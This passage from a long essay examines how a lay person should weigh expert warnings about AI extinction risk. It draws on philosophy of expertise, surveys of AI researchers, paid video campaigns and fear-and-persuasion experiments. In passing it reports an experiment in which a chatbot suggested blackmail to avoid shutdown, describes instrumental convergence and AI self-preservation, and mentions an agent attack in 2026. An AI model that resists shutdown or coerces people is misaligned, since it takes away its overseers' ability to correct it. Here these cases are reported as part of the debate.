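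But whether fear fits depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the question Ruth is trying to answer. She cannot settle it by noticing that she is afraid. Fear can also fit by luck. Suppose the swimmer is frightened only because her horoscope told her to avoid water. Her fear fits because the current is real, but she would have been just as frightened in a paddling pool. Similarly, a warning could leave people afraid of a real danger but no better at judging it.

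### Reasons and verdicts

Ruth can examine the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the 2023 statement contains only a conclusion. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself, but the preamble explains why the organisation published the statement, not why AI might kill anyone.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" explains that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone, but it does not say what the "emerging risks" are. thezvi approved of the ambiguity because it let people with different beliefs sign. Soares suspected that readers would think of AI models hacking companies, while many signatories meant something closer to the end of humanity. If he is right, the wording that attracted so many signatories also made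 the letter less informative. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, so readers cannot check what those people know or stand to gain.

People have to hear of a risk before they can judge it, which is a reason to give them an expert's conclusion even without the reasoning, at least the first time. Ruth learns that there is a question and that some well-qualified people think it urgent. She can then look for their reasons. *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, from the Center for AI Safety, directs readers to several books and the Center's own textbook. The argument is a much weaker reason to keep repeating the conclusion. Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need to hear each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, and with $50 million a year they would aim for roughly 2 billion advertising impressions. They say the messages are simple enough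 for anyone to understand, but a person can understand and remember a message without knowing what would count against it.

A verdict with a long list of names has one advantage over a book in that it creates common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing the July letter. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies can all see that the others want to slow down too. Most of the people he had in mind already have their own reasons for wanting to slow down. For Ruth, the list is evidence about whom to trust, but she still has to find out why the signatories believe the verdict.

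The other arguments give little support to warnings that state a conclusion without reasons. Someone who hears an alarming slogan as well as an optimistic one still has no arguments to weigh. And a speaker who trusts adults with a frightening conclusion has no obvious reason to withhold the grounds for it.

Soares relies on both reasons and authority. He believes that people from many backgrounds will reach a sensible view once they hear "real arguments made with conviction". But he also suggests asking anyone dismissive what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not. A sceptic who has an answer can give it, but one who doesn't may feel pressed to defer. A LessWrong reader preferred opening with "I think" rather than "we can all agree", because "I think" leaves the listener free to disagree.

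### Paying for an audience

For a decade, wealthy donors to AI safety had concentrated on persuading universities, governments and other elite institutions. In 2025 and 2026 some groups turned to online video creators, who already had the public's attention. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argued in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* that people were struggling to form opinions because they had too few reliable and accessible sources. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, made its own films. Messinger (2025) reported on their audiences in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*.

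| Video | What the AI safety group did | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel, 2025–26 | ControlAI published it | Just over 8,000 |
| One YouTube collaboration, 2025 | ControlAI paid for it | 1.6 million |
| An episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* | ControlAI sponsored it | 1.8 million |
| CeSIA's most successful collaboration | CeSIA advised the creator | More than 4 million |
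| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 80,000 Hours made it | 8.9 million |
| *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* | 80,000 Hours made it | 2.7 million |

Viewers spent about 1.4 million hours on the most popular of these, or roughly nine minutes per view. That is long enough to hear an argument, which a headline rarely contains.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of their output concerned AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

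At a Frame event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described his video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then drew 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but the change shows how strongly framing can affect who watches.

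Sponsorship can also hide who chose the frame. Viewers have often trusted a host for years on other subjects, and they may assume that his interest in AI is his own. Viewers who see a "sponsored" label know that the host was paid, but they may not know that the sponsor is campaigning for a ban. When one group pays for videos on several channels, viewers can make Dev's mistake of counting each video as independent evidence.

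Miotti has publicly defended the deals by saying that people, himself included, now get much of their information from creators. ControlAI's leaders have also been accused more broadly of being deceptive about their concern with existential risk. Miotti has answered by pointing out that the organisation puts extinction on its homepage and has warned of it openly for years. This is a fair answer about ControlAI's aims, but it helps only viewers who know that ControlAI is involved and look it up.

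Sponsors can easily count views and actions. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* praises a video on the channel Siliconversations that showed viewers how to email their representatives in 17 seconds with a ControlAI tool. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. *Stop chasing views*, a guide for creators, treats changes in belief as a step towards changes in behaviour. But a viewer could change their beliefs or send an email without being able to explain the argument or name a good objection to it.

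Hank Green offered a better defence than any of the sponsors. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants his viewers to meet a variety of views, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, with Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who follow him closely can therefore compare several positions, including his own. Those who saw only the *SciShow* episode, whose subject ControlAI had paid for, heard a conclusion that Green himself doubts.

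## The view that relying on experts is unavoidable and can be reasonable

Many philosophers who study expertise think that on most questions people cannot work through the arguments until they no longer need to take anyone's word. They think people who insist on this ideal, which critics and defenders of the warnings often share, end up with worse beliefs. They see nothing wrong with Ruth relying on experts about AI, as long as she has good reasons to trust them. But AI experts disagree, so she has the difficult task of deciding how much weight to give each of them.

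### What nobody can check alone

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He might never understand some of it, however long he worked. He had struggled with first-year calculus, so he doubted he could ever follow the case for relativity.

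Hardwig's solution was that people can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. Ruth may not know how an AI model learns, but she can find out that a researcher has spent years studying it. Her belief then depends on the researcher's. Such a chain can be long, but Hardwig says it has to end with someone who has the evidence. The teachers' ten verdicts in the staff room led back to only two articles.

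Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who had recorded 47 events involving "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists together spent perhaps 50 working years collecting the data, and five groups in different regions then analysed it. Many contributors to such a paper could not say how the team had reached a particular number. If taking other people's word ruled out knowledge, nobody would know what the experiment found.

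Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A lay person may raise objections, but she has to let the experts judge them, because only the experts fully understand the methods. He accepted that she may refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or has given in to pressure from colleagues. He noticed that such accusations matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. That may be why so much of the criticism in September 2026 concerned motives, since readers who could not assess Amodei's claims about swarms of agents could still ask what he stood to gain.

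### Setting one's own reasons aside

Preemption is the view that an expert's opinion replaces a listener's own reasons on a matter rather than being added to them. The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's work on authority. When two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a disagreement about a fence, they expect her ruling to end the dispute, and neither should weigh it as just one more argument. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012. On her account, people who conscientiously judge that someone else is more likely than they are to get a subject right should adopt that person's beliefs about it and stop relying on their own reasons.

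Deferring to an expert can make a person right more often. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions on a subject correctly, Ruth answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 of every 100 questions, and the expert will be right on about 36 of those. If Ruth always follows the expert, she scores 90%. If she instead trusts her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, her score falls to 75%.

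Her own opinion still contains some information. When she and the expert agree, they are right 93% of the time, and when they disagree, the expert is right only 86% of the time. A perfect reasoner would always give the expert's answer but would be a little less sure of it after a disagreement. In *Deference to Experts*, an overview of the debate, Worsnip explains that supporters of preemption would give up this small gain because real people overrate their own judgement and are likely to do better if they ignore it.

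In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption with a different argument. They say an expert's belief usually gives a lay person an "undercutting defeater", a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer gives you much reason to think it is red, though it may be. Similarly, the expert has usually evaluated whatever evidence Ruth has, and done it better than she has. Ruth can usually assume this, so she should stop drawing her own conclusions from that evidence.

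Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption would oblige people to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. She prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony listeners weigh with everything else they know. Worsnip thinks her objection is stronger against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, because scientific truths can sound absurd to outsiders.

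Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, is more concerned about what happens when the listener and the expert agree. Suppose Ruth has worked out why a machine with almost any goal might resist being switched off, and she then learns that an expert holds the same view for the same reason. His agreement suggests that her reasoning was good. Under preemption, she should replace that reasoning with the bare fact that he agrees, which would leave her with the same belief but less understanding. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, counts understanding, along with true belief and knowledge, among the goods that make someone an authority.

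A supporter of preemption could reply that Ruth can still understand the argument as long as she doesn't let it affect her confidence. But then she has to keep her reasons clear enough to use, and she will need them as soon as someone asks her to support a ban on chip exports.

### Thinking for oneself about disputed questions

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) compares three ways of approaching a public controversy, which he calls credulity (adopting the view of most experts), scepticism (giving up on finding the answer) and critical thinking (assessing the arguments and evidence for oneself). Teachers usually recommend critical thinking, but Huemer argues that it is rarely the best way to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones.

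If the experts agree, a lay person who checks their work may reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, reach a different one and probably be wrong, or stay undecided and miss the truth. If the experts disagree, the question is evidently hard, and she is unlikely to succeed where they have failed. Similarly, few people would tell a friend with stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself.

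Huemer also asks professors to imagine a student who, after passing a critical thinking course, studies a dispute in ethics and reports which theory is correct. Hardly any professor would adopt the theory on the student's word. If the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to trust, it is odd to tell the student to trust it.

Huemer makes an exception when bias has kept many experts from thinking carefully and ordinary people are less biased. Ball's criticism of the AI industry could fit this exception, since he believes that working there makes people less reliable about the danger. But Huemer wants evidence for both conditions. Showing that experts are biased is not enough if the public is equally biased, perhaps because of films about killer machines.

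The argument concerns what one person should believe on one occasion, but a habit of deferring has further effects. Worsnip notes that people who always defer may never develop the skills that would let them stop. The habit can also make groups less accurate. A large crowd whose members are each slightly better than chance can be very accurate, but only if they judge with some independence. If everyone follows the same few experts, nobody is left to catch the experts' mistakes.

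Under Huemer's rule, Ruth would suspend judgement about extinction from AI, because experts disagree about it. That is different from assuming there is no danger. Someone who suspends judgement about whether a mushroom is poisonous would still be unwise to eat it. Ruth can likewise support precautions while undecided about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. She also cannot put off voting until the experts agree.

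### Deferring without losing control

Brown (2024), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, argues that patients can remain autonomous while they depend on doctors. People need true beliefs to act on their values. A man cannot make an autonomous decision to have a vasectomy unless he knows that it will make him infertile, and he may learn that from a doctor. Autonomy also does not require people to decide alone. Relatives who help a patient work out what she cares about can make the decision more her own. A doctor's word is a kind of evidence, so the patient can ask how reliable it is.

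Relying on doctors becomes a problem when patients overestimate what doctors know. In research that Brown cites, 28% to 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple numerical questions wrong, such as turning a percentage into a number out of 1,000. A patient who assumes that her doctor is good with numbers may give too much weight to his reading of a screening test, and Brown counts that as a loss of autonomy. Ruth would lose autonomy in the same way if she assumed that Coxon's years at AI companies had taught him how governments would handle a crisis.

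Some decisions also depend on values, and medical training gives doctors no special authority on those. Doctors typically consider removing the breast and removing only the tumour with added radiotherapy equally good treatments for primary breast cancer, so the choice depends on what matters to the woman. An AI researcher may know more than Ruth about how likely a catastrophe is, but not about how much medical progress people should give up to make it less likely. The 2023 statement was partly a value judgement, because it said what the world's priorities should be. Worsnip uses the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" to describe experts claiming authority over such questions.

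Brown adds that even a patient who knows her doctor's limits is often better off deferring, and that going against medical advice can be hard in practice. Ruth has more freedom than a patient, because nobody can refuse her treatment for disagreeing with Hinton and she can take months to decide.

### Choosing between rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another without becoming an expert. He calls a statement "esoteric" if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice often cannot judge it directly, but can still watch how the two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression.

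Goldman proposed four other checks: how many other experts agree with each side, how qualified judges rate the rivals (including through degrees and other credentials), whether either rival is biased, and how often each has been right before. To illustrate bias, he cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A whole field can also share a bias, for instance by exaggerating its findings to attract money. That could apply to people whose grants depend on AI being dangerous as well as to people whose salaries depend on selling it.

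He thought an expert's past record might be the best check. Novices can often use it despite lacking expert knowledge, because many esoteric statements become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Some AI forecasts are easier to check than others. "AI 2027" attached dates to many developments, so Ruth can compare them with events. Amodei's worry that a swarm might be able to take over the internet is harder to score, because he could have been right about the possibility even if nothing happens, and no one can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

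Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned similar checks into a procedure for anyone with a high-school education and a search engine. She ranks expertise from lay people up to leaders of a field who have won its major prizes. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also asks whether experts answer their critics. Her example is a man who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man repeats his claim, and an observer who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not replied.

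Ruth can use this test on both sides of the AI debate. If a sceptic says that people can always switch a dangerous AI off, and a researcher replies that a system with a goal would have a reason to prevent it, the sceptic should answer that reply. Someone who warns of extinction should likewise answer a critic who asks how a hacking incident could lead to it. Viewers need to see an exchange before they can apply the test, which is one reason Ball's complaint about the missing follow-up question on CNN matters. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, would also require experts to help public discussion and not obstruct it. An expert who responded to Ruth's questions with a list of prizewinners would do badly by that standard.

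Anderson's ranking is harder to use because it works only if Ruth knows which field is relevant. Hinton and Bengio are at the top of computer science, and they argued their case to other scientists in the journal *Science* in 2024, but the risk of extinction from AI also involves politics, security and economics. Worsnip describes a more general difficulty. Lay people need to know whether an expert is reliable, but they can rarely check this. They can easily check whether someone has the status of an expert, which does not guarantee reliability.

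### What AI experts think

Anderson applied her procedure to climate change. A survey of the scientific literature had found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and that none rejected it. Anderson argues that lay people, who can find such a survey within minutes, should accept the consensus. She advises people to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus.

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, thousands of AI researchers gave widely differing estimates of the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean much more than a median. A journalist could truthfully report either that half of the researchers put the chance at one in 20 or less, or that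 the average estimate was about one in six.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the causes of such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and people in the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. The table gives the average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

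| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

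All three groups tended to agree with the last statement, and 77% of the whole sample did. But 43% also thought people generally overstate the risks. Ruth could reasonably conclude that most of these experts took catastrophe seriously as a subject, but she could not tell from their answers how likely a catastrophe is.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Only 21% of his respondents knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds the worry far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field also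 gave each participant a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

The survey has other weaknesses. About nine in ten of the people he emailed did not respond, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than the rest. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, about ten people at most, and most of them had done the same fellowship in Cambridge. Both surveys also predate the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

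Ruth can't tell whom to believe just from knowing what each group is familiar with. The safety researchers knew more about the arguments for danger and slightly less about some technical parts of machine learning. She will favour them if she thinks the question is mainly about how systems much more capable than today's would behave, and the other group if she thinks it is mainly about how current systems work.

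### How much one warning is worth

Hardwig denied that an expert's belief is itself evidence for what the expert believes. Worsnip and many other philosophers now disagree, and if they are right, Ruth can treat a warning as she would any other evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, then shows how far it should move her. She compares how likely the expert would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely he would be to give it if it were not:

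odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She believes the expert would warn the public 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Among 1,000 technologies as uncertain to her as AI, she would expect the danger to be real for 100 and the expert to warn about 90 of those. She would also expect him to warn about 270 of the other 900. Of his 360 warnings, 90 would be correct, so a warning about AI should raise her estimate to 25%.

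Suppose he would still warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 80% of the time if it were not. He gives the same 90 correct warnings along with 720 false ones. Only 90 of the 810 warnings are correct, so Ruth should raise her estimate from 10% to about 11%. He sounds equally alarmed in both cases and is equally good at noticing real dangers, but she learns almost nothing from his warning in the second case because he would probably have warned her even if the danger were not real.

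If warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, as some critics say, company leaders would give them whether or not the danger was real, and the second calculation would apply. A warning can be much stronger evidence when the speaker loses something by giving it. A warning from someone who would speak out only 30% of the time if the danger were real, and 5% of the time if it were not, would raise Ruth's estimate from 10% to 40%. Coxon, who gave up his equity, may be closer to this case.

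Even a disinterested expert can give uninformative warnings. Avitabile and Demichelis describe an example from Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus in which two teaching assistants each report a student for cheating. One accuses students only when he is sure, while the other would rather accuse an innocent student than miss a cheater. The teacher should therefore draw different conclusions from the same report, depending on who made it. Similarly, a scientist who thinks that missing a real catastrophe would be far worse than raising a false alarm may warn people on slight evidence. That could be a sensible policy, but listeners need to know that he follows it to interpret his warning.

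### How many voices a list contains

After one expert has given a warning, Ruth has to decide what a second expert's agreement adds. Goldman argues that it adds something only if the second expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower would agree in either case, so his agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that even someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the principle and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey points out that most real experts check at least some of one another's work, so for them the question is how much their agreement adds.

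Statistics offers a way to measure the degree. Suppose that *n* people each estimate a quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average, which measures how much it is likely to stray, is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. For *m* completely independent people, it would be 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to whom the group is equivalent:

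*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 350 signatories count as 350/105.7, or about 3.3 independent voices. Ten signatories count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7.

| Correlation between errors | 10 signatories count as | 350 signatories count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A list's effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however long the list is. If the correlation *r* were 0.3, the first 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would also have an effective number of about 3.3. Ten people from different fields and countries, with a correlation of 0.05, would have twice the effective number of either list.

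The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula is a rough guide to signatures because it describes averages of numerical estimates, whereas signatures all express agreement. But many AI researchers have read the same books and worked for the same few companies, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. Optimists who share an employer have the same problem. A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who refused to sign, which is why Anderson asks whether a survey's sample was representative when she looks for a consensus.

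### When dependence is reasonable

Two people can rely equally on the same expert, one reasonably and the other not. Suppose Ruth and Tom both believe what Dr Lin says about AI, though neither can follow her technical papers. Dr Lin then takes a large fee from a company that would profit from her advice, stops answering her critics and repeats claims that other researchers have refuted. When they hear about this, Ruth trusts her less, while Tom makes excuses for her and believes her as firmly as before.

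Tom's dependence was unreasonable even while Dr Lin was reliable, because he would have trusted her even if she weren't. The two cases differ in whether the listener's trust would change if the source became unreliable. Goldman's test for a second expert and the calculation about warnings rest on the same idea. Neither a follower's agreement nor an expert's warning adds evidence if it would have been given whether or not the claim was true.

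Ruth does not have to watch Dr Lin herself. She can rely on journalists and rival researchers to notice if something goes wrong, as long as their reports would reach her and she would take them seriously. If she follows only Dr Lin and people who repeat what Dr Lin says, those reports won't reach her. The test also allows preemption, so Ruth may set aside her own opinions about AI, but she has to keep using her judgement about the experts.

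Distrust can fail the same test. As Worsnip argues, a theory that all the experts are biased justifies ignoring them only if there is good evidence for it. If someone would still dismiss scientists after the scientists had given up their shares, published their evidence and answered their critics, that person's distrust is as fixed as Tom's trust.

The test is harder to pass for AI than for most subjects. If a weather forecaster has become unreliable, her errors will usually show within weeks, but Ruth could depend on a mistaken expert on extinction for years without seeing a failed prediction. She would have to notice subtler changes in the expert's interests, replies to critics and record on shorter-term questions. If she has no other evidence, she has reason to hold the belief she took from the expert less firmly than she would hold a forecast of rain.

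## Whether frightened people weigh arguments better or worse

To notice that an expert has stopped answering critics, Ruth must be able to follow the argument while its subject frightens her. Psychologists have tested this ability in people who were afraid of cancer, global warming or the dentist's drill. Many of their experiments measure how well a person tells strong arguments from weak ones, which is the first sign of independent judgement.

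### How the experiment works

The researcher writes two messages that argue for the same conclusion, one with good reasons and one with poor reasons, and checks with a separate group that attentive readers can tell them apart. She then frightens some of the participants, gives each person one of the messages and asks how far they agree with it. Careful readers will agree much more with the message that has good reasons, while people who hardly notice the reasons will agree about equally with either. The gap in average agreement between the two messages therefore indicates how carefully a group has read.

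*A new perspective on the relation between fear and persuasion* (Rosenthal, 1997) describes three possible effects of fear. It might motivate people to read closely because the subject now matters to them, or it might distract them. They might also use the fear as a shortcut, assuming that anything so worrying must call for action. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree), illustrate each possibility.

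| Readers | Strong message | Weak message | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Frightened and distracted | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Frightened and more attentive | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Frightened and using fear as a shortcut | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The distracted readers agree more than the calm ones on average (5.75 against 5.0), but only because they miss the flaws in the weak message. The attentive readers read more carefully than the calm ones, but their average agreement is the same. Readers who use fear as a shortcut agree more with both messages, but they can tell the strong message from the weak one as well as calm readers can.

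Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) point out in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that systematic processing takes time and effort, so people often rely on shortcuts. Fear could make the effort seem worthwhile, or it could use up the attention the effort requires.

### In the dentist's waiting room

People are hard to frighten in a laboratory because they know that a psychologist won't let anything terrible happen to them. For *Negative Emotion and Superficial Social Processing* (1992), Baron, Inman and colleagues instead studied 34 patients at a dental clinic in Iowa who were waiting for a student dentist to fill a tooth. Half listened to a graphic two-minute description of the injection and the drills, and the other half heard about the benefits of fluoride in drinking water.

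All the patients then heard a speech against raising the state sales tax. The researchers had deliberately filled the speech with bad arguments. The speaker conceded that the tax would pay for road repairs and police, then replied with remarks such as "just thinking about another tax makes me mad". An audience of about 15 people applauded him. Patients who followed the reasoning should have found the speech weak, while those who relied on the applause might have liked it.

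Among patients who arrived at least slightly nervous, those who heard about the drills rated the speech's quality 5.90 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.51 for those who heard about fluoride. Among the calmest patients, hearing about the drills made no reliable difference to the rating. The frightened patients recognised as many statements from the speech as the others did, so they apparently heard it but judged it less critically. Their opinions about the tax did not differ from the others'.

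This experiment had no strong speech, so it could not measure how differently people responded to strong and weak ones. The nervous patients might have been kinder to any speaker, good or bad. The groups were also very small, with 6 to 12 people in each.

In a companion study, 48 patients heard sentences describing stewardesses and librarians, then estimated how often they had heard each adjective applied to each job. Everyone overestimated how often they had heard stereotypes, such as a studious librarian, but the more anxious patients overestimated by more. Baron and colleagues did not create this anxiety, so some other difference between anxious and calm patients might explain the result.

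They considered two explanations for such effects. Strong emotion might reduce a person's total capacity for attention, or frightened people might have the same capacity but devote more of it to the threat, leaving less for a speech about sales tax. If the second explanation is right, frightened people should read more carefully when the message is about what they fear.

Baron and a different group of colleagues tested this prediction in *Negative emotion and message processing* (1994). They frightened dental patients in the same way, but then played either a strong or a weak message about fluoridated water, which might spare a listener future fillings. This time the frightened patients distinguished between the two messages better than the calm ones did, because fear made the weak message less persuasive. Baron (2001) reports in *Arousal, Capacity, and Intense Indoctrination* that the average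 persuasion score was 6.1 among frightened patients who heard the weak message and between 7.2 and 7.5 in the other three groups.

Physical arousal may itself make careful thought harder, so attention may not be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Sanbonmatsu and Kardes that Baron and colleagues cite, people who had just exercised were influenced more by a speaker's status and less by the strength of the arguments, even though exercise gives people nothing to worry about.

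Rosenthal ran a larger version of the test with students and found weaker effects. To frighten some of them, she used a questionnaire about their risk of heart disease or ulcers that almost guaranteed an alarming score. It asked whether they *ever* felt too stressed to function, while the reassuring version asked whether they *always* did. Fear relevant to the message widened the gap between strong and weak arguments for only one of the two diseases, and that result was borderline statistically significant. Irrelevant fear did not narrow the gap, although the sales tax experiment suggests it should have.

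### When the message is about the thing people fear

The fluoride result is encouraging because a warning about AI, too, frightens people about the subject they then have to judge. Other studies of this kind of fear are less encouraging. According to *Introduction of Section*, an overview of research on communicating cancer risk, Jepson and Chaiken found in 1990 that people with a chronic fear of cancer noticed fewer logical errors in messages about cancer than other people did. The study didn't create this fear, so it can't show whether fear made these people careless or whether people who think less critically about health may be more likely to develop such a fear.

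Hale, Lemieux and Mongeau (1995) compared more and less frightening messages in *Cognitive Processing of Fear-Arousing Message Content*. Readers of the less frightening messages showed signs of systematic processing, while readers of the more frightening ones relied on shortcuts. But people who were anxious by temperament processed the messages systematically, which seems to conflict with the finding about cancer. A general tendency to worry may make people check things, while a long-standing dread of one disease may make them want to stop reading about it, but neither study tested this explanation.

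In a 1992 experiment by Gleicher and Petty, which Baron describes, moderately frightened people read a message's arguments less carefully than calm people did when it opened with a strong recommendation from an expert. Without that opening, they read just as carefully as calm people. One explanation is that the recommendation let frightened people expect reassurance, so they could relax without checking the expert's answer and may not have wanted to discover that it was flawed. By this reasoning, Ruth would be most likely to skip the arguments if a warning about AI began with a prizewinner's confident endorsement of a plan.

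The intensity of fear also seems to matter. Meijnders, Midden and Wilke (2001), in *Communications about Environmental Risks and Risk-Reducing Behavior*, aroused no, moderate or high fear of global warming in people, then gave them strong or weak arguments for energy-saving light bulbs. Moderate fear made people more favourable to the bulbs only when the arguments were strong, while high fear did so whichever arguments they read. Baron describes similar results from Meijnders (1998), in which very frightened people found weak arguments as persuasive as strong ones.

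In most of these experiments, people judged arguments about a remedy. The dental patients judged fluoridation, and the people worried about global warming judged light bulbs. Nobody asked either group to assess the evidence that tooth decay or global warming was dangerous. The results are therefore better evidence of how Ruth, once frightened, might judge Anthropic's proposed ban on chip sales than of how she would judge Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

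Liberman and Chaiken asked women to judge whether a danger was real, using medical articles on whether caffeine was linked to a breast disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the studies that found a link more harshly than other women did, but they were no harsher on articles that denied it. They looked for flaws mainly in the evidence that threatened them. A programmer who depends on AI for his living might treat a warning about it the same way. Frightening information can therefore make people too critical of a warning as well as too trusting.

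*Introduction of Section* also describes an attempt to reduce this bias. Some women who consumed a lot of caffeine first answered questions about their own acts of kindness. The questions were written so that everyone would score well. These women were more willing than others to believe that caffeine was linked to the disease. This suggests that women resisted the evidence partly because they wanted to think well of themselves, and that a small boost to their self-image reduced the need to dismiss it. However, at the end of the session, the women who had received this boost reported weaker intentions to cut down on caffeine.

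### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

People may also stop reading. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes backfire. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. They lose interest if the threat seems minor, but if it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

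People who see a serious threat and a useful response try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. People who see a serious threat but no useful response try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Ruth might react this way if she believed that AI could kill her family and that nothing she did would make any difference. She would then try to avoid both further warnings and criticism of them.

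Witte built on work by Howard Leventhal, who distinguished danger control from fear control in 1970. Rosenthal describes an earlier experiment by Leventhal and Watts that seems to show both responses to the same message. A more frightening warning about smoking made people more likely to follow its advice to smoke less, but less likely to get the chest X-ray it also recommended. Smoking less reduces the chance of lung cancer, whereas an X-ray might reveal that a person already has it.

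Self-esteem can also affect how people respond to a frightening message. In a study of tetanus injections by Dabbs and Leventhal, a more frightening message strengthened the intention to get the injection among people with high self-esteem and weakened it among people with low self-esteem. The researchers thought that those with low self-esteem had temporarily lost their ability to cope. Rosenthal, however, was not convinced by this line of research. She found only one published experiment that had set out to manipulate danger control and fear control directly, and the manipulation had no effect on attitudes or intentions.

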